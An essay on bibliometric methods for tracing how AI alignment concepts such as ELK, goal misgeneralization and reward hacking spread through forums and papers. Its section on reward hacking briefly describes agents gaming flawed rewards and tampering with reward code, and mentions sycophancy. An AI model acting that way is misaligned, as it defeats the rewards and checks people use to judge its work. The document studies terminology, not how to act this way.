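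Links are a stronger sign that a writer found a post useful. LessWrong records them as pingbacks. The author of *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*, a LessWrong post, queried the site's database to find posts that readers might have overlooked in its annual review. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, mirrors the ranking as *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*. It lists each post's karma (its score from readers' votes), its number of pingbacks and the total karma of those pingbacks. These are five of its top 100 posts from 2022:

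| Post | Karma | Pingbacks | Total karma of pingbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities | 870 | 158 | 12,484 |
| Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer | 862 | 27 | 1,836 |
| A post on how Burns and colleagues' "Discovering Latent Knowledge" paper serves wider alignment plans | 240 | 16 | 1,575 |
| ELK prize results | 135 | 17 | 1,235 |
| Prizes for ELK proposals | 143 | 20 | 1,022 |

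The first two posts have almost the same karma, but "AGI Ruin" has nearly six times as many pingbacks. Karma reflects how much readers liked a post, whether or not anyone later used it. It also tends to rise as a site gains readers, and one commenter on the ranking preferred to adjust it for this inflation.

The last three posts are about ELK or closely related work, and their order depends on whether they are ranked by pingbacks or total karma. "Prizes for ELK proposals" has the most pingbacks of the three but the lowest total karma, because total karma gives more weight to links from popular pages. "It's Probably Not Lithium" reached the top 100 with only five pingbacks, which had an average karma of 186. Another commenter suggested a version of PageRank, Google's method of giving more weight to links from pages that many others link to.

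Authors can also raise these counts by linking to their own posts. Nine of the top 100 posts belong to one series, "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety", and posts in a series often link to one another. The ranking's author defended counting self-links, arguing that popular follow-up work is a useful signal about the original post even when the same person wrote both. That is a fair argument when the aim is to find good posts, but uptake means use by other people, so a study of uptake should exclude self-links. It should also state whether links from comments count, which one reader of the ranking had to ask.

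Researchers can learn little about ordinary use from a list of top posts. LessWrong users published 5,330 posts in 2022, according to the site's *voting results for the 2022 review*, so the top 100 make up less than 2 per cent of them. The 2022 ranking also excludes ARC's announcement, which came out in December 2021. To trace ELK, researchers would need every link to the announcement and to the Google document, with the date of each.

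Searching by tag, the topic label on a post, can find discussions of ELK that never use the name. However, tag counts are biased towards topics that someone has labelled. Users can also add tags to old posts, so an ELK tag on a post from 2019 is not evidence that anyone used the name in 2019.

### Finding posts through reference lists and Google Scholar

Researchers can find citations from papers to posts even when a database has no record of the post, because reference lists usually include web addresses. Finke and colleagues' paper cites one LessWrong post, seven pages from the websites of AI companies and research organizations, and ARC's Google document. Researchers can extract the references from each paper in the corpus, search them for the domains of forums and laboratories, and group the matches by post.

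Web addresses often need repair before they can be matched. In text extracted from Finke and colleagues' PDF, a line break splits the word "modifying" in the address of an Anthropic post. LessWrong addresses contain a code that identifies the post, followed by words from its title, and the code is safer to match. ARC's document is harder to find by address because Finke and colleagues cut off the part that identifies it. A second search for titles can catch such cases. It would also find the post on "Discovering Latent Knowledge" from the ranking above, which is in the reference list of *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

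Google Scholar lists some forum posts, but unpredictably. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares many readers with LessWrong, noticed that Google Scholar had begun to include their posts, sometimes under the wrong titles. A search restricted to that forum returned only about 48 results. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how the posts had got there. One academic thought Google had found them because papers cited them, in which case Google Scholar would over-represent cited posts. A search engine specialist thought Google's software classified some pages as scholarly and inferred their titles from the code.

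Websites can make indexing by Google Scholar more reliable by adding hidden tags that give the title, author and publication date. The owner of one personal website reported getting pages into Google Scholar this way, and a developer of the Effective Altruism Forum was preparing to add the tags. If a forum adds the tags in 2023, its posts may start appearing in Google Scholar that year, which can raise the count for a concept even though people are writing about it no more than before.

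### One work in several versions

The same work may exist as a post, a report and a paper, each with its own citations. To measure the influence of the work, researchers should merge the versions and count each citing paper once. Suppose that a concept first appears in a forum post, then in a laboratory's report and finally in an arXiv paper:

| Version (invented figures) | Date | Papers citing it |
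|---|---|---|
| Forum post | November 2021 | 12 |
| Laboratory report | March 2022 | 9 |
| arXiv paper | January 2023 | 30 |
| Simple sum | | 51 |
| Merged work | November 2021 | 44 |

The three versions have 51 citations between them, but these come from only 44 papers, because five papers cite two versions and one cites all three (51 − 5 − 2 = 44). A database that covers only the arXiv paper would find 30 of the 44, missing 32 per cent, and would date the concept 14 months too late.

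Merging the three versions into one work lowers a count of documents that contain the name. If the name first appeared in the arXiv paper, the idea dates from November 2021 but the name dates from January 2023. Langosco and colleagues renamed their concept between versions in this way, so researchers should record both dates.

It isn't always clear which documents to merge. In 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum wrote a LessWrong post called "A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking", about a network that suddenly learns to generalise after a long period of memorising. In 2023 they and three co-authors released the arXiv paper "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" on the same subject. A program that matched titles and authors would probably treat these as separate works, and so count the post's 48 pingbacks in the 2022 ranking separately from the paper's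 citations. A reasonable rule is to merge two documents if the later one presents the same central result, and to report the count with and without the doubtful cases.

### Whether to move posts to arXiv

Many of these problems would shrink if researchers put their posts on arXiv. A LessWrong post from August 2022 urged them to do this more often and suggested the ELK report as a candidate. Its author argued that arXiv papers are easier to find in Google Scholar, collect visible citations and establish who contributed an idea. Machine learning researchers may also feel more comfortable citing them. A former research consultant added that summaries of evidence for government and industry almost always left out work that academic search tools did not index.

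The main objection to converting posts into papers is the time and money it takes. One commenter spent less than 20 hours writing a post and another 89 converting it into a paper. Including a co-author's work, the conversion took roughly 150 hours. The commenter thought much of that time was well spent, since it went into new text, figures and citations, but that the work on academic style and page layout added little. Nanda was paying someone about $200 to convert the grokking post.

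arXiv can also refuse a submission. It rejected the grokking post first as a plain PDF and then again after proper typesetting. It also rejected the series on brain-like AGI that fills nine places in the 2022 ranking. Experiences varied widely, however. One commenter complained of waiting weeks for a decision, while another had 28 papers on arXiv, had never had a delay and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one.

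A paper may also have fewer readers than a post. One participant in a related discussion estimated that a forum post that only links to a long PDF loses about 80 per cent of its readers. Others recommended putting the paper on arXiv and a readable summary on the forum, which would keep most of those readers but take more work. Some posts don't suit arXiv, and even the person who made the original proposal thought that most LessWrong posts should stay off it.

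One commenter wondered whether better work would replace the ELK report within two years, because the report was "a bit rambly". Papers were still citing it in 2026, so a founding document can keep being cited without being on arXiv. If the report had been on arXiv, it might have been cited more, and *MechELK* might have credited it.

Authors with time, money and experience of academic publishing are more likely to move their posts to arXiv, and experiments fit the usual paper format more easily than theory. This may be part of why Kirchner and colleagues found theory mostly on the forum and experiments mostly on arXiv. A count limited to arXiv will therefore understate the spread of concepts whose supporters mainly write posts.

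It is less clear how many extra citations arXiv brings. One supporter of the proposal pointed to a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people target it. The paper began as a post and received seven citations in its first year on arXiv and 50 more since. But authors probably choose their strongest posts to convert, and those might have attracted citations anyway. A better test would use works that moved to arXiv long after their release, such as Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which was added more than a year later. Researchers could check whether citations to these works rose more after the move than citations to similar reports that stayed off arXiv did over the same months.

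## Listing every name a concept has had

Searching for only one name will undercount a concept, even in a corpus that includes forum posts and shared documents. Reward hacking and its close relatives, for example, go by at least six names. A synonym set lists every name people have used for a concept, including names they have since abandoned. Without one, a count may rise or fall only because researchers have switched names.

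### Building the list

The best place to start is the related-work section of the founding document, where authors usually mention earlier names for similar problems. Those names lead to older works, and researchers can follow the related-work sections back until they stop finding new names. To find later names, they should check which name each paper citing the founding document uses for the idea. Surveys help most because they group papers with different vocabularies under one heading. For every name, researchers should record who used it, when, and whether its meaning was the same as the current name's, broader, or narrower.

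The next step is to add variants, both in spelling (British and hyphenated forms) and in grammar. Shah and colleagues write of a "misgeneralized goal" and Langosco and colleagues of a "goal misgeneralizing policy", and an exact search for "goal misgeneralization" matches neither phrase. A search for words that begin with "misgenerali" within three words of "goal" would match both. Dropping "goal" would make the search too broad, because it would also match "capability misgeneralization", which Shah and colleagues describe as a system that stops working.

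Researchers should then read a sample of the results to estimate precision and recall. They need a rule for deciding whether a paper is about the concept, whatever name the paper uses for it. The three conditions that Shah and colleagues set for their examples of goal misgeneralization would work well. The model must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, it must visibly keep its capabilities, and it must do almost as well as possible at some other non-trivial task. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties, which meets all three conditions. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which fails the second condition.

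### From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization"

Langosco and colleagues first posted their paper on arXiv in May 2021 as "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning". The current version has "Goal Misgeneralization" in its title, and in a passage on terminology they explain that an earlier version used "objective robustness failure". They changed the name to avoid confusion with reward misspecification (rewarding the wrong thing) and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. Evan Hubinger had already used the old name in a 2020 Alignment Forum post, so a search for it should include the forum.

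The change of title can cause a database to misdate the term. All versions of an arXiv paper share one identifier, and a record that combines the first submission date with the latest title would date "goal misgeneralization" to 2021, when the paper used another name for the concept. Researchers can avoid this by downloading the first version, which arXiv keeps. Matching by title would also fail, because the two titles differ by more than the 25 per cent allowed by the rule described earlier.

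The two papers cite each other, so citations don't show which came first. Langosco and colleagues credit the name to Rohin Shah, while Shah and colleagues cite the Langosco paper as earlier work on the problem. This is another reason to date an idea and its name separately.

Langosco and colleagues also list older terms from informal discussions, which they trace back to at least 2016: "subsystem reasoning", "optimization daemons", "inner optimizers" and "inner alignment". These discussions were about goal misgeneralization caused by mesa-optimization, so the terms are narrower or at least have a different focus. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a related term, the "reward-result gap", which is the difference between the reward an agent was given and the reward it seems to be optimizing. But Leike and colleagues include cases where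 training stalled or the agent explored too little, and an agent that is merely badly trained has not misgeneralized a goal. A search for "reward-result gap" is still worth running if someone reads the matches.

Mesa-optimization should not be in the synonym set for goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues treat it as a separate phenomenon and say that their experiments do not demonstrate it. A learned optimizer may pursue the wrong objective and so cause goal misgeneralization, but a system can misgeneralize without running any internal search. A mesa-optimizer could also have the right objective but pursue it by unwelcome means, as when a prediction system makes self-fulfilling prophecies. They concede in a footnote that misaligned mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization may be the same thing if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough. They preferred a name that did not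 depend on any notion of optimization. Anyone who merges the two terms is adopting a broad definition of mesa-optimization and should say so.

Reward misspecification is easier to distinguish from goal misgeneralization. A system with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward while misbehaving, whereas a system that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly on a reward that may be correct. A reader can usually check this from a paper's results.

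### Reward hacking and its relatives

Researchers disagree about which names are synonyms for reward hacking. Leike and colleagues use the term for any case where an agent gets more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. They divide it into reward gaming, where the reward function mistakenly gives high reward to unwanted behaviour, and reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the code. Super Mario World has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory tamper with its reward by writing itself a higher score. The distinction matters because a more accurate reward model would reduce gaming, while tampering may call for more secure software and hardware. In a footnote, they add that Everitt and colleagues had called reward hacking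 "reward corruption" in 2017.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) groups the names differently, treating tampering as a special case of reward hacking and corruption as only closely related. It also describes the line between gaming and tampering as somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise any effects of tampering that show up in the state of the environment. If it doesn't, the reward function is flawed, which is what Leike and colleagues meant by gaming.

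Papers from 2026 use the terms differently again. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives specification gaming as another name for reward hacking. This is good evidence that the two are synonyms, because co-author Victoria Krakovna led the 2020 survey that papers usually cite for "specification gaming". *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) treats reward gaming as another synonym and credits that name to Leike and colleagues, who had used it for only one part of reward hacking. It discusses reward tampering separately, along with "wireheading", an older name for direct manipulation of the reward channel.

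*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes between reward hacking and specification gaming, two names that Dharna and colleagues equate. It describes reward hacking research as concerned with what models learn to exploit during training, and specification gaming as a model exploiting flaws in its task during deployment, often because of earlier reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists reward tampering as one form of reward hacking, along with rewriting software tests. The reward hacking section of *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers one study of specification gaming and one of reward tampering, and cautions that the two studies measured related but distinct phenomena.

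| Work | Same as reward hacking | A kind of reward hacking | Separate or only related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues | reward corruption | reward gaming, reward tampering | |
| Skalse and colleagues | | reward tampering | reward corruption |
| Dharna and colleagues | specification gaming | | |
| *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* | reward gaming, specification gaming | | reward tampering, wireheading |
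| *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* | | | specification gaming |
| *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* | | reward tampering | |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | | specification gaming, reward tampering | |

No single list of names fits all seven works. A reasonable compromise is to count twice, once with "reward hacking", "reward gaming" and "specification gaming", and once with "reward tampering", "reward corruption" and "wireheading" added. If both counts show the same trend, the disagreement over definitions hardly matters. If the trends differ, researchers should report both counts and the definition each one follows.

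Names for particular examples of a concept are best counted only when a paper also uses one of the concept's general names. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as reward hacking, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* classes it as specification gaming. But many people who write about sycophancy may have no interest in reward hacking, so adding "sycophancy" to the list could bring in more unrelated papers than relevant ones.

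### One paper with two titles

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, so a study of the concept should include their paper, which circulates under two titles. The title in ICML's 2022 listing is "Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming", and in the abstract there Skalse and colleagues define "reward gaming" and call a safe reward function "ungameable". On arXiv the title ends in "Reward Hacking". The official NeurIPS record has "Gaming" in the title but "reward hacking" in the abstract. The PDF in the same proceedings has "Reward Hacking" in its title, but one reward function in the first figure is still labeled "gameable".

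Researchers who copy the reference from the NeurIPS website will cite "Reward Gaming", and those who copy it from arXiv will cite "Reward Hacking". Suppose that 90 papers cite the work, 60 under one title and 30 under the other. A database that matches titles exactly may hold two records, and someone who finds only the larger one will miss a third of the citations. A looser match works well here because the authors are the same and changing "Hacking" to "Gaming" takes only three edits in a 42-character title, or 7 per cent, far below the 25 per cent limit.

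Merging the records does not settle which name to count. A title search would count the paper under "reward gaming" in the NeurIPS records but under "reward hacking" on arXiv. In one text collection, a single file uses both names, with "gaming" in the file name and "Reward Hacking" in the heading of the text. For a paper like this, researchers should count the concept once and record both names, with the version in which each appears.

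### New names for old methods

Sometimes later authors don't know that their idea already has a name. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, found several examples in natural language processing. Minimum Bayes Risk (MBR) decoding is a way of choosing among several outputs from a language model. It picks the output that agrees best with the others:

chosen output = the candidate *y*′ with the largest Σ *G*(*y*, *y*′), summed over the sampled outputs *y*

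Here *G* measures how similar two outputs are. Researchers in speech and language processing had adopted the method by the 1990s. A newer method called self-consistency asks a model the same question several times and returns the most common final answer. Bertsch and colleagues show that self-consistency is MBR with a *G* that equals 1 if two final answers match and 0 if they don't. If the model answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, each 12 scores three, while 15 and 9 each score one, so both methods return 12.

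Bertsch and colleagues show that range voting and some ways of combining the outputs of several models are also forms of MBR. Yet the share of papers mentioning MBR by name fell in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. (The paper's text puts the peak around 2009, but the caption of its graph puts it in the mid-2010s.) Someone who counted only the name would conclude that researchers were abandoning the idea, when many were using it under other names. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that this may be terminology drift, in which old methods acquire newer names, and that it may partly explain why papers in the field cite so little older work.

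The meaning of a new name can also broaden once the name is widely used. "Self-consistency" first referred to one type of MBR, but as researchers extended the method to other kinds of output, the name became a general term for MBR methods in large language models. A count of "self-consistency" would therefore include both the original method and its extensions.

Renamed work is easier to find by searching if it mentions the old name. The inventors of "crowd sampling" also called their method MBR, so a search for either name finds their work. The paper that introduced Post-Ensemble never mentions MBR and presents the method as a form of density estimation, a technique from statistics, so a search using any list of older names would miss it. Bertsch and colleagues recognised the connection to MBR by comparing the formulas.

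This comparison is usually less clear-cut for alignment concepts, because few of them can be reduced to a formula. Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization analogous to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Several reward functions may explain the same behaviour equally well, just as several goals may fit an agent's training. The analogy is a good reason to read the older literature, but it doesn't justify counting all of it as work on goal misgeneralization.

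Matching formulas also don't show that one work influenced another. The inventors of self-consistency may have reached the idea on their own, in which case their work doesn't count as uptake. Researchers can use a synonym set to measure how much work deals with an idea, but they need other evidence, such as citations, to tell how much of that work came from the founding document.

### One word with several meanings

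Adding names to a search creates the opposite risk, that one of them also means something else. The worst case is "alignment", which Leike and colleagues use for getting agents to behave as their users intend. In machine translation, it means matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation, and biologists align genetic sequences. Searching for "AI alignment" removes most of these other uses but doesn't separate the different research priorities that people within the field call alignment.

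"Control" is harder because its other meanings are common in AI research. Dharna and colleagues write about controlling plasma in fusion reactors, continuous control in robotics and people's attempts to control learning algorithms. Only the last is close to control as a safety topic, and it is much more general. "AI control" is a better search term, but it could still match a paper about an AI system that controls a reactor. Requiring a second term such as "untrusted model" or "subvert" would improve precision but lose some relevant papers.

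A search for "mesa-optimization" returns few accidental matches, since hardly anyone would use the word without having met it in the AI literature. But its meaning has drifted, as described earlier. Some papers on transformers still fit the original definition, although *MesaNet* does not, so removing them all would be a mistake. It is better to keep every match, have two people label the meaning in each, and report a separate count for each meaning.

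Even "reward hacking" can refer to a property or an event. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected total rewards under each function. Suppose that someone wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally, but rewards a robot only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns nothing and is worth 2. The two functions rank these options in opposite orders, so they are hackable even if no robot ever exploits the flaw. A study of how often researchers observe reward hacking should leave out papers that only prove theorems about this property, whereas a study of how far the concept has spread should include them.

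### What a second name does to precision and recall

Suppose that 60 papers in a corpus deal with an idea. Thirty use its current name, 15 use only an old name and 15 use neither. A search for the current name returns the 30 relevant papers and 10 irrelevant ones, so precision is 30/40, or 75 per cent, and recall is 30/60, or 50 per cent. Adding the old name brings in 15 more relevant papers and raises recall to 45/60, or 75 per cent. The effect on precision depends on how many irrelevant papers come with them:

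| Search | Relevant papers | Irrelevant papers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current name | 30 | 10 | 75% | 50% |
| With an old name that adds no irrelevant papers | 45 | 10 | 82% | 75% |
| With an old name that adds 5 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 75% |
| With an old name that adds 30 | 45 | 40 | 53% | 75% |

Precision stays the same if the old name brings in one irrelevant paper for every three relevant ones, as the current name does. An unusual phrase such as "objective robustness failure" would probably do better than that, and "inner alignment" might do worse. With only 85 papers to read, even the last search is worth running, because readers can remove the 40 irrelevant papers by hand but can't recover papers that a search never returned.

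The missing papers can also distort comparisons over time. If most of the 15 papers with the old name are early, a search for only the current name will make interest seem to grow faster than it did. Renaming can also lower the propagation score, which compares how often a term appears in papers that cite a paper containing it with how often it appears in papers that don't. If an author takes the idea from a paper that used the old name but writes the new one, the score doesn't count that link.

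No choice of names will raise recall above 75 per cent here, because 15 relevant papers use neither name. In a real study, nobody knows in advance how many such papers there are. Reading a random sample of the rejected papers worked for a whole field, but it won't work for a single concept. If 15 relevant papers are among 50,000 others, a sample of 600 will probably contain none of them.

A better check is to collect relevant papers without relying on the names, then see how many the search had already found. Suppose researchers follow citations and find 24 relevant papers, 18 of which are among the 45 from the search. The search's estimated recall is 18/24, or 75 per cent, and the estimated total is 45/0.75, or 60 papers. The small test on Finke and colleagues' reading of the ELK literature used the same reasoning.

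Papers found through citations are probably more likely than others to use the listed names, because people who cite a founding document tend to adopt its vocabulary. The estimate therefore probably overstates recall. Surveys organized by problem give a fairer test, especially if they were written by people from another field, who would have searched for the idea using their own terms.

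## Counting a term over time

Once researchers have a corpus and a list of names, they can count how many documents use a concept's name each year. The procedure Losee (1995) used in *The Development and Migration of Concepts from Donor to Borrower Disciplines* still works. Losee counted each document once if the term appeared in its title or abstract, no matter how many times. Losee then divided the count for each two-year period by the total number of documents in the database for that period, and dropped any point on the graph that came from fewer than eight documents in four years.

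Searching full texts finds more mentions of a term, but changes in how papers are written can distort counts over time. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that the share of computer science papers on arXiv with a "Related Work" section rose from 32 per cent in 2015 to 66 per cent in 2025. Authors often mention neighbouring concepts in that section, so passing mentions of a term could rise without any growth in interest. Reference lists also nearly doubled in length, from 682 to 1,261 words, and a full-text search for "goal misgeneralization" will match cited titles such as "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning". Researchers should therefore remove the references before searching and record which section each match comes from.

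Monthly counts can help track a young term, but they require more precise dates than yearly counts. When a database has only the year of publication, it often records the date as 1 January. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026), about 8.5 per cent of the engineering articles had that date, enough to create a false peak every January. Cokyasar kept these articles in the yearly counts but excluded them from the monthly ones.

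### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a term appears in 3 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2021 and in 24 in 2025. These two counts are invented, but the totals below are real and come from the three-conference count described earlier.

| | 2021 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the term (invented) | 3 | 24 | 8 times |
| All accepted papers | 4,674 | 12,249 | 2.6 times |
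| Safety papers | 31 | 744 | 24 times |
| Term's share of all papers | 0.06% | 0.20% | 3.1 times |
| Term's share of safety papers | 9.7% | 3.2% | one third |

A term's apparent growth depends on the measure. The number of papers using this term, which shows how much work uses it, grew eightfold. Its share of all papers grew threefold, so it gained ground in machine learning. Its share of safety papers fell by two thirds, because the safety field as a whole grew 24-fold. A funder who saw only the last figure might conclude that researchers were abandoning the concept, although eight times as many papers were using it.

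The last share is also correct only if every paper using the term is a safety paper. If 10 of the 24 papers were on general machine learning, as *MesaNet* probably is, the 2025 share would be 14/744, or 1.9 per cent.

A different definition of safety can reverse the trend in a term's share of safety papers. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, uses a broader definition and adds conferences on language processing. It counts about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, roughly a threefold rise. The three-conference count rose more than fifteenfold over the same years, from 48 to 744. If a term appeared in 10 safety papers in 2022 and 50 in 2025 in both corpora, its share would fall from 21 to 7 per cent by the narrow count but rise from 1.7 to 2.5 per cent by the broad one.

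Sources also disagree about the total number of papers, though less. For 2021, Silva and Oduro list 4,376 papers at the same three conferences, about 300 fewer than in the table. With their totals, the term's share of all papers would grow 2.8-fold instead of 3.1-fold. Anyone who reports a share should give the total and its source, so that readers can check the effect of using a different total.

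### When the counts are small

A count of 3 could easily have been 1 or 6 by chance. If papers using the term appear independently, 3 papers are compatible with an underlying rate of 0.6 to 8.8 a year, and 24 papers with a rate of 15 to 36. (These are 95 per cent ranges from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.) The measured threefold rise in the term's share of all papers is therefore compatible with anything from a slight fall to a sixteenfold rise. The fall in its share of safety papers is also uncertain, because the range of 2 to 26 per cent for 2021 overlaps the range of 2 to 5 per cent for 2025.

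Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because one research group may write several of the papers. Pooling years helps, as does counting the separate groups that use the term. If the counts are still in single figures, listing the papers is better than drawing a trend line.

### New phrases and their reuse

Arts, Melluso and Veugelers built a measure of reuse that works for phrases as well as words, which is useful for alignment because many of the field's new terms combine older words. Their New Phrase measure is the number of noun phrases in a paper's title and abstract that had never appeared before. New Phrase Reuse applies the word score described earlier to these phrases, so each one counts once, plus once for every later paper that reuses it. For example, they trace "polymerase chain reaction" to a 1986 paper by Kary Mullis and find it in 116,146 later papers, so that phrase alone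 adds 116,147 to the paper's score. They calculated the scores for 75,295,921 papers in OpenAlex from 1901 to 2023, and didn't count a phrase as new if it appeared in texts from before 1901.

The test of these measures used 584 papers that had contributed to Nobel Prizes, each matched with another paper from the same journal, year and subfield. New Phrase distinguished the prize papers better than any other measure that can be calculated when a paper is published, and New Phrase Reuse did best overall. The official Nobel documents also mentioned 92 per cent of the new phrases in the prize papers, so most of these phrases named something important. But prize papers are extreme cases, and the measures were less good at telling ordinary research papers from literature reviews, a distinction closer to the one that matters for most alignment papers. They also missed some important work, including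 the prize-winning papers on how cells use the protein ubiquitin to mark other proteins for destruction.

The measure doesn't suit every new term. "Goal misgeneralization" is a noun phrase, but the software might pick out only "latent knowledge" from "eliciting latent knowledge", and people in other fields may have used that shorter phrase earlier. Searching for the full name would be safer.

### What a first appearance can show

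The earliest document in a corpus to contain a phrase proves that the phrase existed by that date, but its author may not have coined the phrase, because the corpus may be missing earlier uses. In a corpus without ARC's report, "eliciting latent knowledge" would appear to come from whichever indexed paper used it first. A corpus of titles and abstracts would also miss a phrase that a paper introduces in its main text.

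Some coinages give an old word a new meaning, so the word's first appearance doesn't show when the new meaning began. Losee mentions that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was encouraged to call one of his quantities "entropy" because its formula resembled the one in thermodynamics. A search for the first use of "entropy" would find the earlier term from physics. "Alignment" and "control" also had earlier meanings, so researchers have to read the texts to date the new ones.

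Even a correct first appearance doesn't show where later authors found the phrase. Arts and colleagues found that only a small minority of the papers that reuse a new phrase cite the paper that introduced it. Authors who don't cite that paper may have learned the phrase from a later paper, a talk or a colleague, and a few may have invented it independently.

### How often new terms survive

Most new terms spread very little. Arts and colleagues found about 27 million new phrases, after excluding those that appeared only once, and 1.6 per cent of them were reused 120 times or more. Cheng and colleagues, whose study of nearly 60,000 terms appears earlier, counted a phrase as a new idea only if it had appeared at least 120 times. Their terms had therefore already spread widely, and a new term should not be expected to spread as they did.

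Even fewer concepts spread beyond academia. In *Will This Idea Spread Beyond Academia?* (2020), Cao, Cheng and colleagues tracked about 450,000 scientific concepts that emerged between 1995 and 2014. Only about 2.7 per cent of the concepts reached patents, and about 11.3 per cent of the biology and health concepts reached clinical trials. In their predictions, they counted a concept as transferred once at least five patents or trials had used it.

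The 2.7 per cent figure is probably too high for new phrases in general, because Cao and colleagues found their concepts with software that favours prominent phrases. But it also misses later transfers, because their patents end in 2014 and the newest concepts had almost no time to reach them. "Search engine", for example, took six years to get from research papers to patents. Patents are also a poor test for many ideas. "Human capital" is one of the concepts that failed to transfer, although economists use it constantly. An alignment concept could likewise change how companies test their models without appearing in a patent.

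Cao and colleagues also found that concepts that later transferred had more authors using them each year and more authors returning to them. The gap widened as the concepts aged. For a term with only a few dozen papers, it is therefore worth counting how many people other than its creators use it, and how many of them use it again.

### The S-shaped curve and its ceiling

Successful terms tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. A graph of everyone who has used the term so far looks like a stretched S. In Losee's version of the model, *p*ₘ people might eventually use a concept and *p*ₜ have used it by time *t*. The rate at which new people take it up is

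*R* = (*c* ÷ *p*ₘ) × *p*ₜ × (*p*ₘ − *p*ₜ)

where *c* sets the speed. Growth depends on both the people who can pass the term on and the people who have yet to adopt it, and it is fastest when half the potential users have done so.

At the start, *p*ₜ is tiny compared with *p*ₘ, so (*p*ₘ − *p*ₜ) ÷ *p*ₘ is almost 1 and *R* is roughly *c* × *p*ₜ. The ceiling has dropped out of the equation, and early data therefore contain almost no information about it. The table shows two curves that start with three users and have the same speed, *c* = 0.6 a year, but very different ceilings:

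| Years since start | Users if the ceiling is 200 | Users if the ceiling is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 29 | 33 |
| 6 | 72 | 104 |
| 8 | 130 | 309 |
| 10 | 172 | 755 |

After four years the two terms differ by four users, which chance could easily explain, but after ten years one has more than four times as many users as the other. Researchers can estimate the ceiling only once growth has clearly begun to slow. The ceiling should be about twice the number of users at the point of fastest growth.

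The LessWrong post *A Genealogy of AI Safety* tracks the number of arXiv papers on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a method of training models on people's judgements of their outputs. The number rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, almost tripling each year on average. Nobody could have predicted that ceiling from the 2021 figure. Much of the growth came after RLHF had become standard practice outside safety research, so the number of potential users, which Losee's model assumes is fixed, had also grown.

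Renaming a concept can also make interest in it seem to have reached its limit. In psychology, growth in the use of "Attention Deficit Disorder" peaked around 1984, and growth in its replacement, "Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder", around 1990. A curve fitted only to the older name would suggest that interest was running out when psychologists were moving to the new name. Researchers should therefore fit the curve to the combined counts for all the synonyms.

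Drawing a separate curve for each field also helps. Losee found that the growth of the term "chaos" peaked around 1980 in mathematics and about ten years later in education. Losee suggested that the field that peaked first was the source, but added that confirming this would take a study of the citations. For mesa-optimization, separate curves for alignment and general machine learning would show how much of the rise came from papers about transformers.

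### Vocabulary shifts caused by language models

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers have used language models to draft or edit papers, and these models use certain words unusually often. Cokyasar projected each word's 2015–2022 trend in engineering abstracts forward and compared it with actual use in 2023–2025. "Underscore" appeared 24 times as often as expected. "Align" appeared 3.74 times as often as expected, at 52.5 occurrences per million words instead of 14.0.

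The figure for "align" includes "aligning" and consists mostly of ordinary uses, such as "our results align with earlier work". A search for every word beginning with "align" would count these uses too, and their growing use could make alignment research seem to be spreading through engineering. Searching for "AI alignment" avoids most of the problem.

Cokyasar found a rise of 82 per cent over the trend across 31 words associated with language models. The same method gave rises of only 4 to 7 per cent when ChatGPT's release was falsely set in 2018, 2019 or 2020, so the earlier trend explains little of the change. The study can't prove that language models caused the rest, because it has no comparable group of authors without access to them, but the timing and the choice of words make it likely that they did.

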